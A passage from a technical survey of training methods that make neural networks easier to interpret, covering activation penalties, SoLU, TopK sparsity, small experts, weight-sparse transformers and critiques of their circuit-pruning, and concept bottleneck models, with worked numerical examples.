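The two penalties also differ near zero. The L1 penalty pushes an activation toward zero with the same force, λ, however small the activation is, so a barely useful activation can reach exactly zero. The squared penalty's force, 2λa, weakens as the activation a shrinks.

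But a neuron that is rarely active can still have several meanings. Suppose one neuron responds to Colorado and another to knitting, and the two topics never occur together. Merging the neurons leaves the total activity on every input unchanged, so the L1 penalty stays the same. The penalty discourages spreading one concept over many neurons, but not putting many concepts into one neuron. This fits Lecomte et al.'s finding that regularisation can itself produce polysemantic neurons.

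### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, combined two constraints inspired by the brain, requiring activations to be non-negative and penalising their squares, which the researchers call energy. They proved that if a layer encodes independent factors linearly and must keep a fixed total variance, each neuron encodes at most one factor when energy is at its minimum.

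Mixed neurons use more energy because they need a larger constant added to their activation to keep it from going negative. Suppose colour and size are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron for colour needs a constant of 1. Its energy, meaning its average squared activation, is the variance plus the square of the constant, or 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, so one neuron for colour and one for size use 2.67 in total. After a 45-degree rotation, a neuron that encodes 0.71 × colour − 0.71 × size can go as low as −1.41 and needs a constant of 1.41. Its energy is 1/3 + 2 = 2.33, so the two mixed neurons use 4.67. Both pairs carry the same information, but the mixed pair uses 75% more energy.

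Independence matters because it ensures that the extreme values of colour and size occur in every combination. If small values of colour never occurred with large values of size, this mixed neuron could work with a smaller constant.

Whittington and colleagues tested the idea on small linear networks whose inputs and outputs were mixtures of six independent factors. With non-negative activations and penalties on both activity and weights, the networks developed separate neurons for each factor. Removing any one of these constraints left the factors mixed. Sparsity penalties did not separate the factors, so the researchers attribute ReLU's effect in these experiments to non-negativity. In deeper networks with nonlinearly distorted inputs, only the later layers separated the factors.

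A later correction to the paper restricts a second theorem, about layers that must reproduce mixed data, to linear layers. The published version omitted this restriction, and without it the theorem is false. In the counterexample, one neuron carries the positive values of a mixture of two factors and another carries its negative values, so neither needs an added constant. Four such neurons encode both factors with half the energy of the best linear version, although every neuron responds to both factors. Splitting the unmixed factors the same way would use the same energy, so minimising energy no longer favours separation. ReLU networks can split values like this, so the evidence for separation in nonlinear networks comes from experiments and not from the theorem.

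### How a noise assumption separates factors in the β-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a few latent numbers and rebuilds the image from them. For each latent number, the encoder produces a mean μ and a variance σ². The network then draws the number at random from a bell curve with that mean and variance. A widely used version, the β-VAE, minimises

reconstruction error + β × ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

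The second term is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, and then the latent numbers carry no information about the image. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE, and a larger β increases the penalty for encoding information about the image. In trained β-VAEs, a single latent number often tracks a single factor, such as the direction a face is turned.

This was puzzling, because rotating the latent numbers doesn't change the ideal objective that a VAE approximates. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the separation to the noise that the encoder adds independently to each latent number. Designers probably assumed independent noise for convenience, but it distinguishes the latent axes from other directions, much as Adam distinguishes the axes of the residual stream.

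In their example, a decoder turns two latent numbers x and y into three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x and y adds an average squared error of

(16 + 9 + 25)σₓ² + (1 + 1 + 1)σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ².

The logarithms in the objective penalise small noise variances. If the product of the two variances is fixed at 1, the error is smallest when x gets little noise and y gets a lot, and that minimum is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation, both latent numbers strongly affect the error, with coefficients of 30.5 and 22.5. The network can no longer put most of the noise in an unimportant one, so the smallest possible error rises to 52.4.

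Rolínek and colleagues checked this by letting the noise in different latent numbers be correlated, which removes the special axes. On dSprites, a collection of simple artificial shapes, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 scored by an autoencoder without noise.

The mechanism finds directions that affect the image by different amounts, which may not be the factors a person would name. If two factors affect the image equally, rotating them does not increase the loss. This may be one reason the random seed mattered so much in Locatello and colleagues' experiments.

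### SoLU

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of language models instead of the loss. Their function, SoLU, is

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ),

where x is the list of the neurons' weighted sums. Large values suppress small ones. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

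The researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each one and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

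SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU recovered almost all of the lost performance, and the resulting models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

But the normalisation probably reintroduced superposition. It rescales all the activations together, so a pattern that SoLU has shrunk can become large again when no single neuron dominates. In an informal check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalisation than before.

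The ratings would have missed this, because they were based on strong activations from before the normalisation. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying their measure was probably a poor guide to designing monosemantic models. The 35% figure for ordinary models is also far below estimates made with better tools in 2026, so part of SoLU's effect may have been to make neurons quicker to label.

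### Raising and lowering class selectivity

SoLU's cost could come from having more single-purpose neurons or from some other effect of the function. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, had already tried to isolate such an effect in image classifiers by putting a measure of single-purpose behaviour into the loss. Their class selectivity index for a unit is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

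where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. The researchers subtracted α times the average index from the loss, so a positive α raised selectivity and a negative α lowered it.

| α, for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
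|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Even the smallest increase in selectivity tested lowered accuracy. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

A network could reduce this penalty by shifting its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as they strengthened the penalty, so the networks had not simply shifted their selectivity to combinations of units.

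These results are good evidence that image classifiers don't need units devoted to single classes. They are weaker evidence about interpretable units, because a unit can be easy to describe without being selective for a class. For example, a curve detector that responds equally to every class has an index of 0. Raising the index in every layer also pushes early layers towards sorting images by class, when detecting edges and textures that many classes share might be more useful.

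### Keeping only the largest activations

Recent experiments on language models have mostly used a strict limit on the number of active units instead of a penalty. A TopK function keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero.

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied this function to the hidden states passed between layers. They kept 64 values per token in all but the last two layers and phased in the limit over the first fifth of training. The table compares 24-layer models trained on about 20 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

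| Width and type | Validation perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024, ordinary | 11.76 | 56.3% |
| 1,024, TopK | 14.96 | 30.5% |
| 2,048, ordinary | 9.33 | 64.1% |
| 2,048, TopK | 11.63 | 32.6% |

At equal width and depth, the limit raised the loss by 0.24 in the narrower model and 0.22 in the wider one. Takahashi and colleagues call the rise in perplexity modest. Doubling the width made up for it, but the wider TopK model still answered far fewer ARC-Easy questions correctly than the narrower ordinary model, which doesn't support their claim that accuracy stayed largely on par. The benefit was that individual neurons responded to a smaller range of tokens, and amplifying a single neuron associated with work steered the model towards writing about work.

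Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) instead limited the number of active neurons inside the MLPs, so the residual stream stayed dense. They trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the number of neurons and the number allowed to be active. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each of five layers and uses at most eight of them per token.

A language model scored each neuron by describing what activated it and then using the description to tell active from inactive examples. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

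| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, with 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

The ordinary model of the same width scored only slightly better than the narrow one, so most of the gain comes from limiting how many neurons can be active. But the TopK model needed eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss. It has to calculate all 8,192 weighted sums to find the eight largest, so some of the extra computation is hard to avoid.

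Across the 35 models, the loss was roughly

1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256, the width of the residual stream, and K is the number allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. This formula comes from tiny models trained on very simple text, so it may not hold for larger ones.

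Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate one of the sparse ones, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. This is more direct evidence for superposition than most, because the researchers knew which units the dense layer had to compress. The sparse model's circuits were small. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons could reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the model gave its prediction, and the median was 12 neurons.

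### Experts as small as one neuron

Developers already use mixture-of-experts models because activating only a few experts per token saves computation. If this sparsity also makes neurons more readable, developers could get some interpretability without using more computation.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense MLPs, and that the difference grows as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. It describes the experts as specialists in narrow linguistic and semantic tasks rather than in broad subjects or single tokens. But inneratom-ai found that neurons can look selective just because of how the router sorts tokens, so such comparisons have to separate the effect of the sorting from what the neurons do.

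*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) modifies the experts to make them easier to interpret. The resulting model, MoE-X, predicted text better than a dense GPT-2 and slightly worse than Switch Transformer, a standard mixture of experts. The larger of its two versions, with 555 million active parameters, scored higher on interpretability than a sparse autoencoder.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank each expert to a single neuron with no activation function. If z is the layer's input, the output is

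Σᵢ gᵢ × w_outᵢ × (w_inᵢ · z),

where w_inᵢ and w_outᵢ are the neuron's input and output weights. A separate gating network sets gᵢ to zero for all but eight neurons in each group. Once it has chosen them, the layer is just a small linear map. The neurons are still special axes, because the gate selects them one at a time.

Schug compared designs at four levels of training computation and found that this one improved perplexity at each level. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an ordinary activation function to the neurons raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, an increase in loss of about 0.13 to 0.15. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers were active for each token. However, the design needs to store many more parameters than a dense model trained with the same amount of computation.

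The evidence that the design is readable comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Tokens with similar meanings tended to activate similar sets of neurons. For example, the sets for characters' names resembled one another, and the set for "dog" resembled those for other animals. These results are about groups of neurons, so they don't establish that each neuron has a single meaning.

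### Whether single-purpose units help or harm

Three results support the view that single-purpose units harm performance. Leavitt and Morcos lost accuracy when they raised selectivity, SoLU without normalisation reduced performance, and the TopK models had higher perplexity. Superposition could explain these losses. Some researchers have tried to discourage such units. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists a 2024 study by Wang, Di and colleagues on "proactively inhibiting" monosemantic neurons.

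By contrast, Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks had slightly lower loss when they were more monosemantic, provided there were more neurons than features. Sparse experts can also improve performance for the same amount of computation. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of models designed to be readable, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability and performance can be compatible. They warn, however, that strong sparsity can make training harder and limit what a model can express.

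Much of the disagreement arises because the comparisons hold different things fixed. As in the toy models, a wider layer can make up for the performance lost to readability at a fixed width. If the sparsity also saves computation, as it does with small experts, the more readable model can even perform better. The results from the children's-story models are consistent with this, since 1,024 mixed neurons performed as well as 8,192 much more readable ones.

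The methods also encourage different properties: class selectivity, low activity or a describable meaning. A unit can have one of these without the others, so a result about one doesn't settle the dispute about the rest. The performance loss that Leavitt and Morcos measured may come from forcing units to follow class labels, and the gains from sparse experts may come from their extra parameters rather than from more readable neurons. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare models that have the same size, computation and number of active neurons and differ only in how many meanings each neuron has.

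## Training with most weights set to zero

Limiting how many units are active doesn't limit the connections between them. In Turner and colleagues' tiny language model, readable features still had millions of connections, many of them useless or harmful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections themselves by training small language models with up to 99.9% of the weights set to zero, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the main advantage of weight sparsity is being certain that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights.

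A limit on nonzero weights also leaves a network far fewer ways to scramble its representations. In the earlier example of colour and size, the network with separate units has two nonzero weights per layer, while the rotated one has four. Their losses are equal, but a limit of two nonzero weights per layer rules out the rotated one. The same applies to the residual stream, because rotating it would turn most of the zeros in the surrounding matrices into nonzero weights.

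### How the training works

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, called channels. They learn to predict the next token of Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser, AdamW, updates the weights in the usual way.
2. In each matrix, the procedure keeps a fixed number of the weights furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero.

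If training keeps only the two weights furthest from zero in a matrix of four, 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The optimiser still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so one of them can become nonzero again if a later update moves it further from zero than one of the kept weights.

Training starts with all the weights, then steadily lowers the number allowed to be nonzero over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The limit also covers the embeddings and biases. The only exception is a dense table that adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current token. People can read this table directly, and the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

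The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each of several points in a layer. This mild limit improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but a much stricter one made it worse.

Another way to get sparse connections is to charge for them:

total loss = task loss + λ × (number of nonzero weights).

The number of nonzero weights changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient and training must use a smooth approximation. Gao and colleagues tested an approximation from 2018 on a small language task and found that it gave a slightly higher loss than the fixed limit at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties also tended to set all the weights to zero, after which the model stopped learning, so the researchers had to set a lower limit on the penalty.

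### Finding and counting circuits

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They divided the model into nodes, which are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

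The search gives each node an adjustable number. Nodes with positive numbers stay, and the procedure fixes every other node at its average activation over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to lower

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept),

where k sets the price of a node. Keeping or deleting a node is also a jump, so the procedure uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place when it calculates gradients. The weights of the model don't change during the search, although a final step rescales and shifts the output scores. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

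### How a model closes a string

The clearest circuit decides whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in four steps:

1. The embedding of the opening quotation mark writes its type into the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read this information. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects quotations. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
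3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string.
4. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

An attention head scores each token and divides its attention in proportion to the exponential of the score. Suppose the string so far has ten tokens, and the opening mark scores 5 while the other nine score 0. The mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94% of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head copies 0.94 or −0.94 to the last token, and the sign determines the answer.

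The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope that someone could trace a circuit this small without examples of the task. However, only some of its nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training text. Interpreting each circuit also took a researcher about a day, and the team chose the three circuits it studied by hand because those circuits looked simple.

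### Predicting a model's mistakes

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head has a channel that detects opening brackets, and the head averages that channel's signal over all the preceding tokens. A second head makes the model output two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which may fall below the threshold. When the researchers lengthened the lists, the complete model did begin to close nested lists with a single bracket. Putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list could also make the model add an extra bracket to the list. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

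Predicting these errors is stronger evidence than a good score from the pruned circuit alone, because a circuit that merely reproduced the right answers on the original examples would have been unlikely to predict them. But this circuit is harder to trace than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified account leaves out some attention channels and neurons that have another 1,217.

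### Circuit size and capability

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Fixing the nodes of a sparse circuit at their average values, while leaving the rest of the model intact, badly damaged performance on the task.

Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent. A dense circuit with ten channels and ten neurons that take input from them has 100 edges between them, because every weight is nonzero. A sparse circuit with the same nodes might have only 15. Having fewer edges makes the sparse circuit easier to read, but the sixteenfold difference in edges doesn't show that the sparse model uses far fewer nodes.

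The researchers also varied the total number of weights and the number that could be nonzero:

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Rises | Falls |
| Larger total, same number of nonzero weights | Falls | Falls |

At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but reduces capability. Widening the model improves this trade-off, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the greater choice of where to put the nonzero weights. Choosing positions for a million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million places and 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights can therefore express more, and it also has fewer of them per neuron.

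Training for longer lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so even in a sparse model, improving predictions can reduce readability. Measures of readability can also conflict with each other. The researchers tried replacing each node's activation with one of just two values, which would make the node easier to describe. This tended to work better with more nonzero weights, but those also made the circuits larger.

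### Limits on scale and efficiency

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its specialised matrix units but only about 60 trillion on its general ones, so multiplying by all the zeros is often quicker than skipping them. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which the researchers hope to fix.

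The researchers don't expect sparse models to reach the capability of the best dense models. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and concepts in the more complex circuits were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A small amount of superposition may be useful even in sparse models, or much wider models might remove it. The researchers suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, which could save computation and make the network less likely to use the same weights for unrelated computations.

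They also suggest building a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, to look for patterns that also occur in larger models, or training a sparse model to explain a dense one on a narrow but important subject such as deception. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise lists extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as a way around the inefficiency of training sparse models. In his post, Leo Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside of the approach, which he accepts because training one makes the circuits so clean.

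### Bridges to a dense model

To connect a sparse model to a dense one, Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards three things:

- The translated activations match the real ones.
- A computation that starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one gives the dense model's output.
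- A computation that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one does too.

A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. In a test with two four-layer models, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, the dense model had to predict whether a line ending in "True" continued with a colon, as after "while True", or a new line, as after "return True". Changing a channel in the sparse model raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply than in the first test.

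These results show that the bridges translate two chosen features well enough to control the dense model. The dense model may still compute those features differently from the sparse one, because the bridge training mostly rewards matching activations and outputs.

### Drori's critique of the pruning

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name was female. In another, it had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. On both tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits, counted this time in nodes, than a dense model at the same task loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits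 than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they didn't describe what the complete models were doing:

- Pruning could solve a nonsense task. Drori changed the correct answers so that "is" followed a male name and "when" followed a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% right, compared with about 10 nodes for similar performance on the real pronoun task.
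- An important step could disappear. In the complete model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned version, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining channels were almost silent except at names.
- Nodes changed their meaning. One node responded positively to male names in the complete model but negatively to female names in the pruned one.
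- Circuits could follow a different rule. In the pruning examples for the task with two names, the names always had opposite genders, so "use the opposite of the second name's gender" also gave the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time. Many pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

The last result came from searching the same model 100 times with different random starts, and 77 of the searches reached the target loss. Some circuits followed the right rule and others the wrong one, so a researcher who ran the search only once could have drawn either conclusion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such searches are sensitive to randomness and to settings such as the learning rate.

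Deleting nodes can create behaviour that the model didn't have. Suppose four nodes add 3, 1, −2 and −2 to the score of a wrong answer, so that their effects cancel out in the complete model. If the search deletes the two negative nodes, the other two add 4, and the pruned network confidently gives the wrong answer, which the complete model would not do. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the search can find many such combinations.

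Normalisation makes this easier. The last step before the output divides the activations by their overall size. A node's contribution of 1 becomes 0.1 when the overall size is 10, but 0.5 if pruning reduces that size to 2. Drori prevented this increase by keeping the divisors from the complete model, and the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender names in one model but worse in another, so this change alone didn't solve the problem.

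Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The critique doesn't apply equally to all the original evidence. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues' test with long lists used the complete model, so pruning can't have created the errors they predicted. But they acknowledged that their circuits did much worse under stricter tests, such as replacing an unneeded node's activation with its value on some other text instead of its average.

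### Testing circuits against an adversary

A commenter on Drori's post proposes a harder test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary chooses which of the others to delete to maximise the loss. A faithful circuit should still work, because no combination of the other nodes should matter. In the example above, a circuit made of the two positive nodes seems to favour the wrong answer strongly, but an adversary could bring the total back to zero by leaving the two negative nodes in place.

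Without some restrictions, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each input. The commenter's group, which works on splitting a model's weights into simple parts, makes the adversary choose the same deletions for a whole batch of examples. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial deletions to train VPD, the decomposition method that Linsefors cited, and applies it to a whole language model.

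In a related but separate test, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*) looked for inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the models they came from. Two of the three failed to behave like the full model on some inputs.

Drori proposes repeating the comparison of sparse and dense models using a pruning method that finds faithful circuits. The sixteenfold difference could shrink or grow, since both kinds of model might need larger circuits. Drori also suspects, without having checked, that recent circuits made of ordinary neurons have the same problem. Arora and colleagues' circuits, for example, passed tests that set all other neurons to their average values, but an adversarial test would be harder to pass.

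### What individual weights do

Researchers can avoid pruning by testing when each weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a candidate rule for where the weight matters. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

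To test a rule, they compared four losses: L₀ for the intact model, L_off with the weight removed everywhere, L_in with the weight active only where the rule applies, and L_out with the weight active only where it doesn't apply. They calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_in − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)
inverse = 1 − (L_out − L₀) / (L_off − L₀).

Suppose the intact model's loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. If the loss is 2.0001 with the weight active only where the rule applies, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.0009 with the weight active only elsewhere, the inverse is 0.1. The weight therefore matters mainly where the rule applies. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The second condition was needed because a rule that applied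 everywhere would have perfect recovery.

The tests covered two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues with about 99% of its weights set to zero and one from Drori with about 98%. For comparison, they also covered Drori's dense model and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average over ten new pieces of text.

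| Model | Same text | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The results for the dense control models show why repeating the test matters. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested rules on the text used to write them, about one in eight dense weights seemed interpretable, but almost none passed the strictest test. A conference abstract for the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, puts the share of interpretable weights at 17–35% in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones. These ranges match the results of the test on one new text.

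The difference between sparse and dense models remained when the researchers compared weights with similarly large effects on the loss, and when they used other language models to write the rules. But the choice of language model changed the percentages by up to about 30 percentage points, so the ranking is more reliable than the figures. About a quarter of the sparse-model weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test.

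A neuron's weights can also reveal detail that its label leaves out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights with separate rules, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strictest test. The paper points out that weights set to zero are trivially interpretable, but counting them would give a model with 99% zeros a score of at least 99% even if nobody understood any of the other weights. Some weights may have failed because the rules used only nearby tokens and couldn't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". A rule that predicts when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the computation.

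### Later attempts at larger scale

Researchers continue to use small sparse models to study interpretability methods. For example, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models at five levels of sparsity to see how conclusions about circuits depend on the method. Scaling up has been harder, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still called it a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

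Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried sparse training in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 26.77 million nonzero weights in its attention and MLP layers. They compared it with a method that starts from an ordinary trained model and replaces each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ AB.

Each unit between A and B reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others, so researchers can search for circuits made of these units. Yan and colleagues then adjusted the remaining nonzero values to repair the model's predictions.

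| Method | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.884 billion tokens | 3.45 |
| Splitting a trained dense model | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |

The second method used less than 1% as much text, not counting the text already used to train the dense model. It therefore saves training text for anyone who wants to study an existing model, but it is much less clear that it does so for someone building a new one.

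The two methods gave circuits of broadly similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit found in the model trained from scratch hardly harmed its performance, or even improved it, so the search hadn't found the parts that the model needed. This isn't a good test of Gao and colleagues' approach at larger scale, because only about 68% of the model's weights were zero, which leaves an average neuron with roughly 240 of its 768 input connections, and the model had no limit on activations.

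Yan and colleagues also applied their method to one matrix at a time in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. At equal loss, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from a transcoder or a version of VPD. Circuits from exact factorisations of a GPT-2 matrix into dense factors needed more connections than those from the sparse version, which suggests that the sparsity, not the factorisation itself, made the circuits smaller. The units can still interact, and the researchers caution against assuming that each has a single meaning.

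An existing model's attention can also be made sparse. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a trained language model so that each head attends to only a few tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original's, and tracing the influence of one feature on another involved fewer intermediate components. Most of the weights remain nonzero, so the method simplifies the routes between tokens but not the computation inside each MLP.

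## Training with human-named concepts

Sparse weights reduce the number of connections a person has to follow, but researchers still have to work out after training what each part means. Developers can instead choose the meanings beforehand by listing concepts, labelling the training data with them, and training the network to represent each concept in a known place.

### Predicting concepts before the answer

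A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues formalised in 2020, first predicts a score for each named concept and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. The second step is often a weighted sum, so a person can read off how much each concept contributed. Developers can train both steps together with

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the labels and λ sets its importance.

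Suppose a network identifies birds from two concepts, "red breast" and "streaked back", and its second step is

robin score = 4 × red breast − 1 × streaked back
sparrow score = −1 × red breast + 3 × streaked back.

For a photograph of a robin in the shade, the network assigns only 0.2 to "red breast" and 0.3 to "streaked back". These values produce a score of 0.5 for "robin" and 0.7 for "sparrow", so the network gives "robin" a probability of 45% and classifies the bird as a sparrow. An expert who can see the red breast changes that one concept's value from 0.2 to 1. The scores become 3.7 and −0.1, and the probability of "robin" rises to 98%.

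If this photograph is in the training data, its task loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. Its concept loss is the average of −ln 0.2 and −ln 0.7, which is 0.98. With λ = 0.5, the total is 1.29. The concept loss pushes up the "red breast" score for this photograph, regardless of how the second step uses that score. So if the network rotated its two concept scores without changing its outputs, the total would rise, whereas an ordinary loss would stay the same.

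The bottleneck also discards everything the list leaves out. Two red-breasted species with plain backs get the same concept scores, so the network can't tell them apart. Gao and colleagues report in their survey of models designed to be readable that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Hybrid designs add a side channel that carries other information to the second step. CB-LLM, a hybrid for language models, uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel, so the model has to get that information from the concept scores.

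### Leakage

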